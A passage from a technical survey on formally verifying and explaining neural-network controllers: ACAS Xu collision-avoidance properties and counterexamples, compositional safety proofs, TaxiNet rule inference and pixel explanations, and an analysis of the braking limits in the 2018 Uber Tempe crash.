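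This avoided most of the splitting that defeated other solvers. On eight simple test queries with a four-hour limit, the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The ten properties took much longer:

| Property | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the COC score is at most 1,500 | proved for 41 of 45 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 h |
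| 2. Same situation: COC does not have the worst score | proved for 1 of 36, 35 counterexamples | 23 h |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: not COC | proved for all 42 | 7.8 h |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: not COC | proved for all 42 | 3.5 h |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | proved for 1 network | 5.4 h |
| 6. Intruder far away: COC | proved for 1 network | 50 h |
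| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: COC or weak left | counterexample | 11 h |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | proved for 1 network | 28 h |
| 10. Intruder far away, after a strong left: COC | proved for 1 network | 5.5 h |

The completed checks add up to about ten days of computing.

The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were due to a fault in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rank COC last even when the intruder is far away. The developers accepted this behaviour. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault in the network, because its advisory differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

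Current verifiers handle the same problems in seconds. The 2026 verification contest checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 tasks. Ladner and colleagues report a limit of 116 seconds per task. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives results for each task, in which the fastest tool typically needed one to three seconds and the slower ones mostly less than a minute. The Relusplitter benchmark now rewrites ACAS Xu and other networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify, partly because many of the old tasks have become too easy. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how engineers can also run the check from MATLAB.

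### A turn into the intruder's path

Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of a network. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines what happens when an aircraft follows the advisories second after second. It looks for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. It assumes conditions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an ownship that carries out every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

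Bak and Tran first simplified the problem by rounding each state to steps of 500 ft in position, 100 ft/s in speed and 1.5° in heading before passing it to the network. All states that round to the same values then get the same advisory, so a single run of the network covers them all. They divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 sets of states, and their program worked backwards from each set, one second at a time, looking for a path that began outside the system's range. It usually found one in less than a minute. They then replayed the starting states on the original networks, without rounding, and again got near collisions.

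In one of these encounters, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship from behind at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 114 ft/s (68 knots) and the intruder at 1,100 ft/s (652 knots). At the start, the ownship is about 2,200 ft to the left of the intruder's path and moving away from it. If it flew straight on, the intruder would pass about 4,300 ft away after 62 seconds. The networks produce this instead:

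| Time | Distance | Direction of intruder | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 ft | 165° (behind, to the left) | COC |
| 7 s | 54,540 ft | 166° | weak right |
| 30 s | 31,859 ft | −158° (behind, to the right) | weak right |
| 54 s | 7,604 ft | −120° | strong right |
| 61 s | 254 ft | −77° | strong right |

By the end the ownship has turned almost 90° to the right, back across the intruder's path.

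This encounter violates none of the ten properties. The mistake occurs at 7 s, when the network for τ = 0 and a previous advisory of COC, which is the network property 6 covers, issues the first turn advisory. The distance, the direction and both speeds lie within property 6's input domain, but the relative heading is outside it because the formula covers only nearly opposite headings and the intruder is flying 17° to the right of the ownship's heading. The turn still contradicts property 6 as stated in words, so someone who had read only that wording and the word "proved" would have thought the turn impossible.

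Extending the formula to all headings would be a poor repair because it would forbid a slow aircraft from turning while the intruder is far away, which is sometimes necessary. In another of Bak and Tran's counterexamples, a fast intruder comes into range already on course to pass within 500 ft of a slow ownship. The network advises a turn immediately, but the aircraft still come too close. Whether a turn is right depends on where both aircraft will be a minute later, which no simple rule about distance can express.

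Such encounters are rare. About 1 in 88,000 of Bak and Tran's random simulations at equal altitude ended in a near collision. Developers often judge a collision avoidance system by how much it reduces near collisions across many simulations. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some near collisions that would not have happened without it.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a narrow part of the operating envelope. They proved that the system with rounding avoids all near collisions when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. This required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. The original system had a counterexample at 964 ft/s.

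In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had earlier used reachability analysis to prove simpler networks of this kind safe. Bak and Tran point out that the proof for the turning version fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s. It therefore excluded encounters in which the intruder is almost ten times as fast as the ownship.

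### One proof for the plant, one for the network

The ten properties were conditions that seemed sensible for each situation, and nobody had shown that they add up to safe flight. A better method starts from the closed-loop property and derives what the network has to satisfy. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split the task into two claims:

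1. Every controller f that satisfies condition C keeps the plant safe.
2. The network satisfies C.

The first claim involves the physics but no neural network, so people can prove it with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The second is a property of the network that a verifier can check. Together they imply that the network keeps the plant safe for any length of time. After retraining, engineers have to repeat only the second proof.

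Their running example is a car in a crosswind, small enough to work through by hand. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the car's distances from the centre of the road at three successive moments, v its sideways velocity and w the wind. The sensor reading s differs from p by an error e of at most 0.25. The wind changes by an amount d of at most 1 per step, and the controller f adjusts the velocity based on the last two readings:

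p₁ = p₀ + v₀ + w₁

p₂ = p₁ + v₁ + w₂, with v₁ = v₀ + f(s₁, s₀) and w₂ = w₁ + d

Condition C says that whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre,

|f(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25

To prove the first claim, note that v₀ + w₁ equals p₁ − p₀. Substituting this into the second line gives

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + f(s₁, s₀) + d

By condition C, f(s₁, s₀) equals −2s₁ + s₀ + r, where r is smaller than 1.25 in size. Replacing each reading by the position plus its error cancels the old positions:

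p₂ = r − 2e₁ + e₀ + d

|p₂| < 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3

The car therefore stays within 3 units of the centre. The next reading is within 3.25, so condition C applies again, and the same argument holds at every later step. The network's deviation r can push the car sideways, but deviations from earlier steps don't accumulate.

For the second claim, a verifier has to check a two-input network against linear inequalities, which is easy. The controller that always outputs zero fails this condition because the left side is 6 when the readings are s₁ = 3 and s₀ = 0.

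The two proofs are usually done in different programs, and copying the condition from one to the other can introduce mistakes. Daggitt and colleagues write the condition once, in a language called Vehicle, and their software translates it into a training objective for the network, a query for the verifier and a statement for the theorem prover. They connected Vehicle to four provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra) and proved the crosswind result in each. In Rocq they also proved the safety of a medical device with a neural controller, where the plant follows differential equations instead of moving in discrete steps.

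### A car on a highway

A real car keeps moving between its controller's decisions, and the time between decisions can vary. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) handles this with differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic.

They explain the method with a car that must keep its position p above zero and whose controller chooses a velocity v at least every T seconds. A velocity is allowed if p + Tv > 0. If the car is at 10 m and T is 0.5 s, the controller can choose any velocity above −20 m/s. Until the next decision, the position stays between p and p + Tv, which are both positive, so the car never reaches zero.

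Their full model has two cars in one lane of a highway. The other car can change its acceleration at any time, and the controlled car's reaction time and braking power vary within stated limits. The condition for following another car has to cover the worst case. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the next decision is 1 s away, the car in front can brake at 8 m/s² and the controlled car is guaranteed to brake at only 5 m/s². The controlled car may need 30 + 90 = 120 m to stop and the car in front only 56 m, so the gap must be more than 64 m.

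Prebet and colleagues describe three uses for a proved condition. A run-time monitor can check commands against it. If the network ranks several actions, the software can choose the highest-ranked action that meets the condition. A verifier can also prove in advance that the network always meets the condition, so no monitor is needed.

They tried the last option on two networks trained in a highway simulator and found many counterexamples. They also found that the simulator did not match the written specification of the driving task. A network trained in such a simulator can perform well there and still violate a condition derived from the specification.

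### The same method for climbs and descents

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, applied the two-part method to aircraft. They examined related networks whose advisories are climbs and descents instead of turns, so their results do not carry over to the 45 ACAS Xu networks. For the first claim, they used a proof by Jeannin and colleagues of which vertical advisories are safe in which states.

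The second claim was harder to check than in the crosswind example. The formulas for stopping distances and climb paths contain squares and products, but standard verifiers accept only linear inequalities. The condition also joins many cases with "and" and "or", and a simple expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion separate queries. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program that needed about 19,000. It encloses the curved limits between straight lines, groups the cases by input region and rechecks each apparent violation against the exact formula.

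They covered all states within the networks' input ranges in which the intruder flies level and the ownship can still avoid it. The results depended on the previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 min |
| Climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min or more (four networks) | unsafe | 4.1 to 5.5 h each |
| Climb or descend at 2,500 ft/min or more (two networks) | unsafe | 3.7 and 4.5 h |

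For the two safe networks, the guarantee has no time limit. It does not cover the "clear of conflict" advisory, which Teuber and colleagues left out, as earlier researchers had. For each unsafe network, the program listed every region of the input space that contains violations, between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network. In one example, the ownship is under an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then issues an advisory to descend at the same rate, and the aircraft come too close six seconds later. Developers could use these regions to retrain the networks or to decide where a fallback controller should take over.

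A network can violate the condition without causing a collision, because the condition can be stricter than safety requires. Determining whether a counterexample leads to a collision requires simulating it.

### Safety Nets: keeping the part of the table that the network gets wrong

Christensen and colleagues use the table itself as the specification. They train a network on it, run the network at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. The stored advisories form a much smaller table, called the "safety net". In flight, the software first looks up the current state in the safety net and runs the network only if it finds no entry. At the grid points, the combination always gives the same advisory as the full table.

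The method works with a network of any quality, but a worse network needs a larger safety net. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons gave the best balance, with the right advisory at 97% or more of the grid points. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for turns and more than ten times smaller than the table for climbs and descents. However, it needs an extra lookup for every advisory and a new sweep of the whole grid after each retraining.

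Christensen and colleagues could check every grid point because they used simplified tables. Their table for turns fixes both aircraft at 200 ft/s, so it omits the encounter in which a fast intruder comes from behind. The full systems' tables are up to 10,000 times larger.

The guarantee also doesn't cover states between the grid points. A network that is right at distances of 10,000 and 11,000 ft could still give the wrong turn advisory at 10,500 ft. An earlier version of Safety Nets, by other researchers, used bound propagation and exact solvers to prove agreement over whole boxes between grid points. It covered only τ = 0 and one fixed speed for each aircraft, and still required 304,000 boxes. The other solution is to round every state to a grid point before looking it up, as Bak and Tran did. The system then behaves exactly like a table, but with a small error in every input.

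Agreement with the table is only a component property. If the table advises a turn into an intruder's path, the Safety Net will advise the same turn. This is a realistic concern, since Teuber and colleagues note that Jeannin and colleagues showed the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe. The table needs its own closed-loop proof, which would also cover a Safety Net that rounds its inputs to the grid.

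### Sensors, pilots and intruders

Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors and instant turns. This strengthens their counterexamples, because sensor error and turn delay can't explain the failures, but it weakens their proof for fast aircraft, which doesn't cover either problem.

At 54,540 ft, the distance at which the network advises the turn that leads to the near collision, a sensor error of 1° in the intruder's direction misplaces the intruder by about 950 ft, almost twice the near-collision radius. Small errors matter most when the intruder is directly behind, because θ then jumps between −π and π. In one of Bak and Tran's encounters, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right at this jump, a few seconds before the near collision, and they consider the jump its likely cause. With a noisy sensor, the input could jump back and forth several times.

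Requiring a remote pilot to confirm each advisory adds a delay. In the encounter from behind, the distance shrinks by about 990 ft every second, so a five-second delay reduces it by almost 5,000 ft. Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs assume limits on how the aircraft respond to advisories, and when they loosened these limits, unsafe encounters became possible. They restored safety by changing the scores during flight or by making the system alert more readily.

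The assumption about the intruder is the hardest to justify. Bak and Tran assume that it flies straight, and Teuber and colleagues assume in their main results that it flies level. When Teuber and colleagues also considered climbing and descending intruders, they found counterexamples even for the two networks they had proved safe. A turn of only 1.5° per second moves an intruder flying at 1,100 ft/s about 500 ft off its predicted path in six seconds. No advisory can protect a slow aircraft from a faster one that is trying to hit it, so every proof that rules out collisions has to assume some limit on what the intruder does.

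## Rules recovered from a trained network: TaxiNet

For ACAS Xu, people wrote the properties and then checked the networks against them. Researchers from NASA, Boeing and several universities instead started with a trained network, TaxiNet, and looked for properties it already had. TaxiNet is a Boeing research prototype that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway.

A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline in metres and its angle θ to the centreline in degrees. Conventional code turns the two estimates into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024) gives the formula for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s:

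φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the aircraft is 3 m off the line and parallel to it, the correction should be 2.2°. If TaxiNet estimates the offset as 1 m, the correction is only 0.7°, and if it estimates −1 m, the aircraft turns further away from the line. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

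Several networks do this job, and a result for one may not hold for another. Boeing's network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Researchers have trained much smaller ones that solvers can handle. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses another to test a run-time safeguard.

### From neuron activity to a rule

Property inference means extracting rules from a network's recorded behaviour. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that does this in four steps:

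1. An engineer chooses an output property, for example that the estimated distance is within 1 m of the true one.
2. The tool runs the network on thousands of labelled images. For each image it records which neurons in a layer are on (above zero) and whether the property holds.
3. It trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is neuron 53 on?", to predict the property from the neurons. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule, and the tool keeps those on which all the training images had the same result.
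4. It tests each rule on new images and, where possible, has a solver look for a counterexample.

Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Case Study*, applied the method to Boeing's network with 13,885 images. Writing p̂ for the estimate, they found this rule in a layer of 100 neurons:

neurons 33, 53, 64, 67 and 71 off implies |p̂ − p| ≤ 1 m

Its support, the number of images that fit the rule, was 1,792, or 13% of the total. Another rule from the same layer predicts errors:

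neurons 20 and 53 on, and neurons 15, 25, 29, 49 and 95 off, implies |p̂ − p| > 1 m

Neuron 53 is off in one rule and on in the other, so the decision tree probably split on it first. Across both outputs and several layers, the team found 396 rules for correct estimates and 418 for errors. On 2,777 separate images, the best rules for correct estimates were highly precise. The best rules for errors were right more than 70% of the time, so up to three in ten of their warnings would be false alarms.

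To find out what triggers a rule, the team identified the pixels that most influence its neurons. For the correct-estimate rule, these pixels lay between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, where a person would measure the distance. For the error rule, the pixels in one series of images suggested that a blue line on the ground had caused the error. In another series no pixels stood out, probably because the network had detected no feature from which to estimate the distance.

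### What a solver could prove

Kadron and colleagues could not prove any of these rules, because the solver Marabou could not handle the convolutions and smooth activation functions in Boeing's network. They turned to TinyNet, which shrinks each image to 16 × 8 grey pixels and has 32 ReLUs.

Even for TinyNet, they checked a fixed bound, |p̂| ≤ 10 m, because they could not check the accuracy of the estimate without the true distance, which is known only for labelled images. For each series of consecutive images that fit the same rule, they let every pixel vary between its lowest and highest brightness in the series. The solver proved the bound for 33 of 111 series with at least five images. It proved the bound for none of the random series whose images did not share a rule, which suggests that the rules group images that the network processes alike.

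The bound itself gives little assurance. Boeing's network satisfies it automatically, because its code keeps the estimate within 10 m.

For a rule "proved" by the 2025 version of the tool, an engineer should also ask which region the proof covers. The tool first tries to prove the rule for a region that contains all the supporting training images. If that fails, it narrows the region, if necessary to a single image, for which the proof always succeeds. In an example with handwritten digits, the solver proved a rule for the digit 5, with 4,332 supporting images, on the first attempt in 15 seconds. For the digit 2, it ruled out confusion with six of the nine other digits and timed out on the other three, which took 20 minutes in total.

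An inferred rule can also split a hard proof in two. To show that inputs satisfying A always give outputs satisfying B, a solver can use only the early layers to prove that A implies the rule's neuron pattern, then only the later layers to prove that the pattern implies B.

For networks with few inputs, exact calculation can replace learned rules. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, compute every input that leads to a given output when only two dimensions vary. Their map of an ACAS Xu network shows a band of intruder positions, behind and to the left of the aircraft, where the network advises a weak left turn towards the intruder. Images have far too many dimensions to be mapped this way.

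### Error rules as run-time warnings

A rule for errors can serve as a warning during operation, because the software only has to check a few neurons that the network computes anyway. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used such rules as a guard for Boeing's network in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. When an image fits one of these rules, the system discards the estimate and takes another image. After a set number of rejections in a row, it aborts.

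They divided the taxiway into five zones across its width and the heading into three, and counted how often the network chose the right zone:

| | All images | Images that pass the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Right position zone | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Right heading zone | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Aircraft far left, estimated at the centre | 38.2% | 31.5% |
| Aircraft far right, estimated at the centre | 24.0% | 23.2% |

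The guard helps only moderately. It rejected about a third of the images whose heading zone the network got wrong (1,143 of 3,333), but it also rejected 840 whose heading zone the network got right. It had almost no effect on one of the most dangerous errors, in which the aircraft is near the right edge but the network places it on the centreline.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then replaced the camera and network with a table of these probabilities and calculated how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway. The guard lowered this probability, and aborts were very rare. But their model treats successive images as independent. With a 17.9% chance of rejection each time, ten rejections in a row would happen about once in 30 million attempts. Real images taken moments apart look alike, and Kadron and colleagues found an error rule that fitted 34 consecutive images. Aborts would therefore be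 much more common in practice. The model probably also underestimates the risk of leaving the taxiway, because wrong estimates would persist from one image to the next.

### The pixels that settle one estimate

A formal explanation concerns a single image. It is a set of pixels that, if they stay fixed, guarantees nearly the same output however the other pixels change within a stated limit. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, define it with two numbers, the permitted change ε per pixel and the tolerance δ on the output. A set A of pixels explains the output for image x if

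x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in A and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i imply |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

The explanation is minimal if removing any one pixel from A breaks the guarantee.

A toy network with three inputs shows how VeriX finds such a set. Let the estimated distance in metres be

f = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃

with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.45 m. Alone, the inputs can shift the estimate by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 m. VeriX goes through them one by one and lets each vary together with those it has already released:

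| Inputs that vary | Largest shift | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 m | release x₁ |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.6 m | keep x₂ fixed |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.5 m | keep x₃ fixed |

The explanation is {x₂, x₃}, which is minimal. In the opposite order, VeriX releases x₃ (0.1 m) and x₂ (0.3 m in total) but not x₁ (0.7 m), so the explanation is {x₁}, which is also minimal but smaller. VeriX therefore starts with the pixels that seem to influence the output least. In a real network, a verifier replaces these additions, and each failed check produces a counterexample that shows how the output could change.

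On TaxiNet images, the explanations included the centreline and a more distant line, as expected. Some also included an empty stretch of taxiway at the bottom of the image. The absence of a line there is evidence of the aircraft's position, because a line would mean the aircraft was somewhere else.

The guarantee takes a lot of computing. Wu and colleagues report these averages:

| Images | Pixels | Pixels in the explanation | Time |
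|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ε = 5% | 784 | 181 | 175 s |
| Traffic signs, ε = 0.5% | 1,024 | 357 | 854 s |

The explanations for digits grew to 294 pixels when the order was random. For TaxiNet images of 1,458 pixels, with ε at 3%, computing an explanation took 115 seconds for a network with 20 hidden neurons and almost two and a half hours for a small convolutional one. An explanation's size also depends on ε. For one digit, the explanation was empty at 1% because no pixel mattered.

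In the toy network, each input could vary alone without breaking the tolerance, but all three together shift the estimate by 0.7 m, so separate checks don't justify releasing all three. A later method, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), uses CROWN's linear bounds to calculate an upper limit on each pixel's contribution. If the limits for a group of pixels add up to less than the tolerance, the method releases the whole group at once, as it could with x₂ and x₃ in the toy network. *FAME* produced smaller explanations in less time than an improved version of VeriX. Because the bounds overestimate the contributions, some pixels may stay in the explanation unnecessarily.

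Timeouts also make explanations larger, because the usual method keeps a pixel fixed whenever the verifier cannot decide. For a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, the explanation covered too much of the image to be informative. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) therefore separates the undecided pixels from those for which the verifier found a counterexample. The pixels with counterexamples covered only a small area and showed how the digit could turn into another one.

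Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit is more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. The method in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lets the user specify the dangerous mistake. It ranks the pixels by their influence on that mistake and looks for the largest group, starting from the top of the ranking, that can change by ε without causing it. The guarantee holds only while all the other pixels stay the same.

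### Three answers to "why did it do that?"

Suppose an aircraft is 3 m to the right of the centreline, TaxiNet estimates 1 m, and someone asks why. A required property, an inferred rule and a minimal set of pixels give different answers:

| Kind of answer | Example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Required property | The estimate was within its permitted 10 m, so the network met this requirement. | Every input in the domain |
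| Inferred rule | The image produced a neuron pattern that usually comes with errors above 1 m. | All images with that pattern, as far as tests or proofs support the rule |
| Minimal set of pixels | With these pixels fixed, 5% changes elsewhere would have left the estimate almost the same. | Small changes to this one image |

A required property is most useful to certification authorities and to the engineers who design the rest of the aircraft, because they can rely on it without looking inside the network. But it may be too broad to explain a particular mistake, as it is here. Inferred rules are useful for run-time monitors and for the network's developers, who can collect the images that fit an error rule and look for common features.

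An investigator explaining a single event would start with the pixels VeriX identifies. If they lie on a shadow instead of the centreline, the shadow is a possible cause to check. Of the three answers, this one comes closest to what EASA's explainability objectives address, but it cannot show that the estimate was wrong, because VeriX explains correct and incorrect outputs in the same way.

### True but unreadable, or true by accident

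An inferred rule can contain conditions such as "neuron 53 is off", which mean nothing to a pilot or an engineer, and it may fit all its training images by chance.

Gopinath and colleagues' own results include rules that fitted the training images by chance. They used Prophecy to predict when CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, would confuse cars and trucks. One rule for errors used three of the 263,168 neuron values in a layer. It was right for all 21 training images that fitted it, but for only 4 of the 11 new images that did (36%). The reported percentages imply that CLIP was wrong on 33% of all test images, so the rule was hardly better than guessing. The matching rule for correct answers was right 67% of the time, the same as the share of test images that CLIP classified correctly. With so many values and only about 350 training images, a decision tree will almost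 always find some combination that separates the errors from the correct answers.

Testing on new images exposes such accidental patterns, and the TaxiNet rules did much better in that test. They were also supported by far more images, and the largest layer had only 100 neurons to choose from. But testing can't expose an accidental pattern that is present throughout the dataset, such as a marking that appears at only one airport. A formal proof can't expose it either, because a rule can be true of the network even if its pattern doesn't correspond to anything in the world.

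Unreadable rules are less of a problem, because a rule in a run-time monitor has to be accurate but not understandable. Developers, however, need to understand the rule, and the traced pixels give them a hypothesis to test. If the blue line causes the errors, the errors should disappear when a simulator renders the same taxiway without the line.

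## Two automated-vehicle crashes and the rules for braking and pulling over

In March 2018 a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's limits on the vehicle's motion ruled out the hard braking needed. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The car was moving slowly, but its software had the pedestrian's position wrong.

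### Tempe: the last 5.6 seconds

The Uber vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with added sensors and software that did all the driving on mapped routes. An employee in the driver's seat, whom Uber called the operator, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March the vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this record:

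| Time before impact | Speed | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | other | stays where it is |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | vehicle and other, alternating | stays, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | bicycle | stays where it is |
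| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | other | stays, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | bicycle | in the Volvo's path |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | bicycle | in the Volvo's path |

The sensors first detected the woman when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away and tracked her until the crash, but the software predicted her path wrongly. It gave each object a likely goal based on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an object classed as "other", which had no goal, would stay put. The software also used an object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the class changed. Because it kept reclassifying the woman, its predictions never reflected her steady walk across the road.

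The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

At 1.5 s the software planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 s she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency.

### Braking less as the danger gets closer

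Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) above 5 m/s³. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what the software did next:

1. It held back any braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During this time it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.
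2. If the hazard remained and braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision, it braked up to those limits.
3. If such braking could no longer prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

Suppose the vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle in its lane at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s). Within the limits, it needs about 40 m to stop: 25 m while the braking builds up and 15 m at the full 7 m/s². The vehicle stops in time if the software recognises the obstacle at 45 m, but at 35 m the situation counts as an emergency. The vehicle then travels another 19 m without braking, can no longer stop within the limits, and only slows gradually.

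The response therefore weakened as the obstacle came closer. This violates a monotonicity property that most people would want from a braking system, and an engineer could have found the violation by comparing these two cases on paper. After the one-second pause, the system could brake hard only if the hazard had eased, for instance because a pedestrian had walked on.

### What the limits cost in speed

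At a jerk of 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 7/5 = 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s². The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 s before impact, so the car could not have reached full braking in time even without the pause. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts this time to 7/20 = 0.35 s.

If braking begins t seconds before impact, the speed lost is ½jt² while the deceleration is still building up, where j is the jerk. Under the old limit, 1.2 s of braking removes ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s. Under the new limit, the vehicle loses 1.2 m/s in the first 0.35 s and 7 × 0.85 = 6.0 m/s in the remaining 0.85 s. The table assumes that the 7 m/s² cap stayed the same and that the brakes respond at once:

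| Start of braking | Jerk limit | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s before impact (after the pause) | 5 m/s³ | 0.1 m/s (0.2 mph) |
| 0.2 s before impact (after the pause) | 20 m/s³ | 0.4 m/s (0.9 mph) |
| 1.2 s before impact | 5 m/s³ | 3.6 m/s (8 mph) |
| 1.2 s before impact | 20 m/s³ | 7.2 m/s (16 mph) |
| 1.2 s before impact | none | 8.4 m/s (19 mph) |

The pause did more harm than the jerk limit. Without the pause, the vehicle could have slowed by 8 mph even under the old jerk limit, whereas raising the limit and keeping the pause would have slowed it by less than 1 mph. It actually slowed by about 4 mph in those 1.2 s, mostly because it was already slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

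The table slightly understates the benefit of braking, because a slower vehicle also takes longer to reach the pedestrian. Based on the recorded speeds, the Volvo was about 22 m from her when the emergency began. Over that distance, the new limit would have reduced the impact speed from the actual 39 mph to about 23 mph, and the impact energy to roughly a third. With the old limit and no pause, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph.

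Police found in tests that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road. At this rate it would have stopped in 21 m, just short of the pedestrian, but only if full braking had begun instantly.

Earlier recognition would have helped much more than looser limits. Uber replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018, which classified the woman correctly at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Even under the old limits, the car could stop from 45 mph in about 42 m, so the limits were a problem only because the software recognised the danger so late.

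### Why Uber limited the braking

Uber told the investigators that it introduced the pause because of false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that does not exist. A vehicle that brakes hard for no visible reason can surprise the driver behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking, so these figures do not show that false alarms caused them.

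A jerk limit does protect against short false alarms. Suppose the software commands full braking for half a second and then cancels it. Under the old limit, the deceleration rises to 2.5 m/s² and falls back to zero, and the vehicle loses 1.25 m/s (3 mph). Under the new limit, it reaches 7 m/s² and the vehicle loses 3.5 m/s (8 mph), which is much harder for a driver following closely to handle. If the hazard is real, the braking continues to build up.

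The one-second pause is harder to defend. It prevented even the gentle initial braking that the jerk limit would have allowed, and the operator received no signal that the pause had begun. It was also shorter than the 1.1 to 1.6 s that attentive drivers take on average to respond even to an expected hazard, according to an engineering analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission after the San Francisco crash. The pause could therefore work only if the operator had already noticed the danger.

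False alarms are an even weaker reason for the third rule, which prevented hard braking even after the software had spent a second checking the hazard. The NTSB accepts that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system under development, but criticises combining it with a rule against braking hard when the vehicle could no longer avoid a collision.

The value of a limit also depends on how many false alarms occur for each real emergency and how severe the injuries are in each case. A low-speed rear-end crash usually does less harm than hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph, but it could happen far more often. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Its report therefore does not show whether false hard braking would increase at 45 mph.

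### Other causes in Tempe, and what Uber changed

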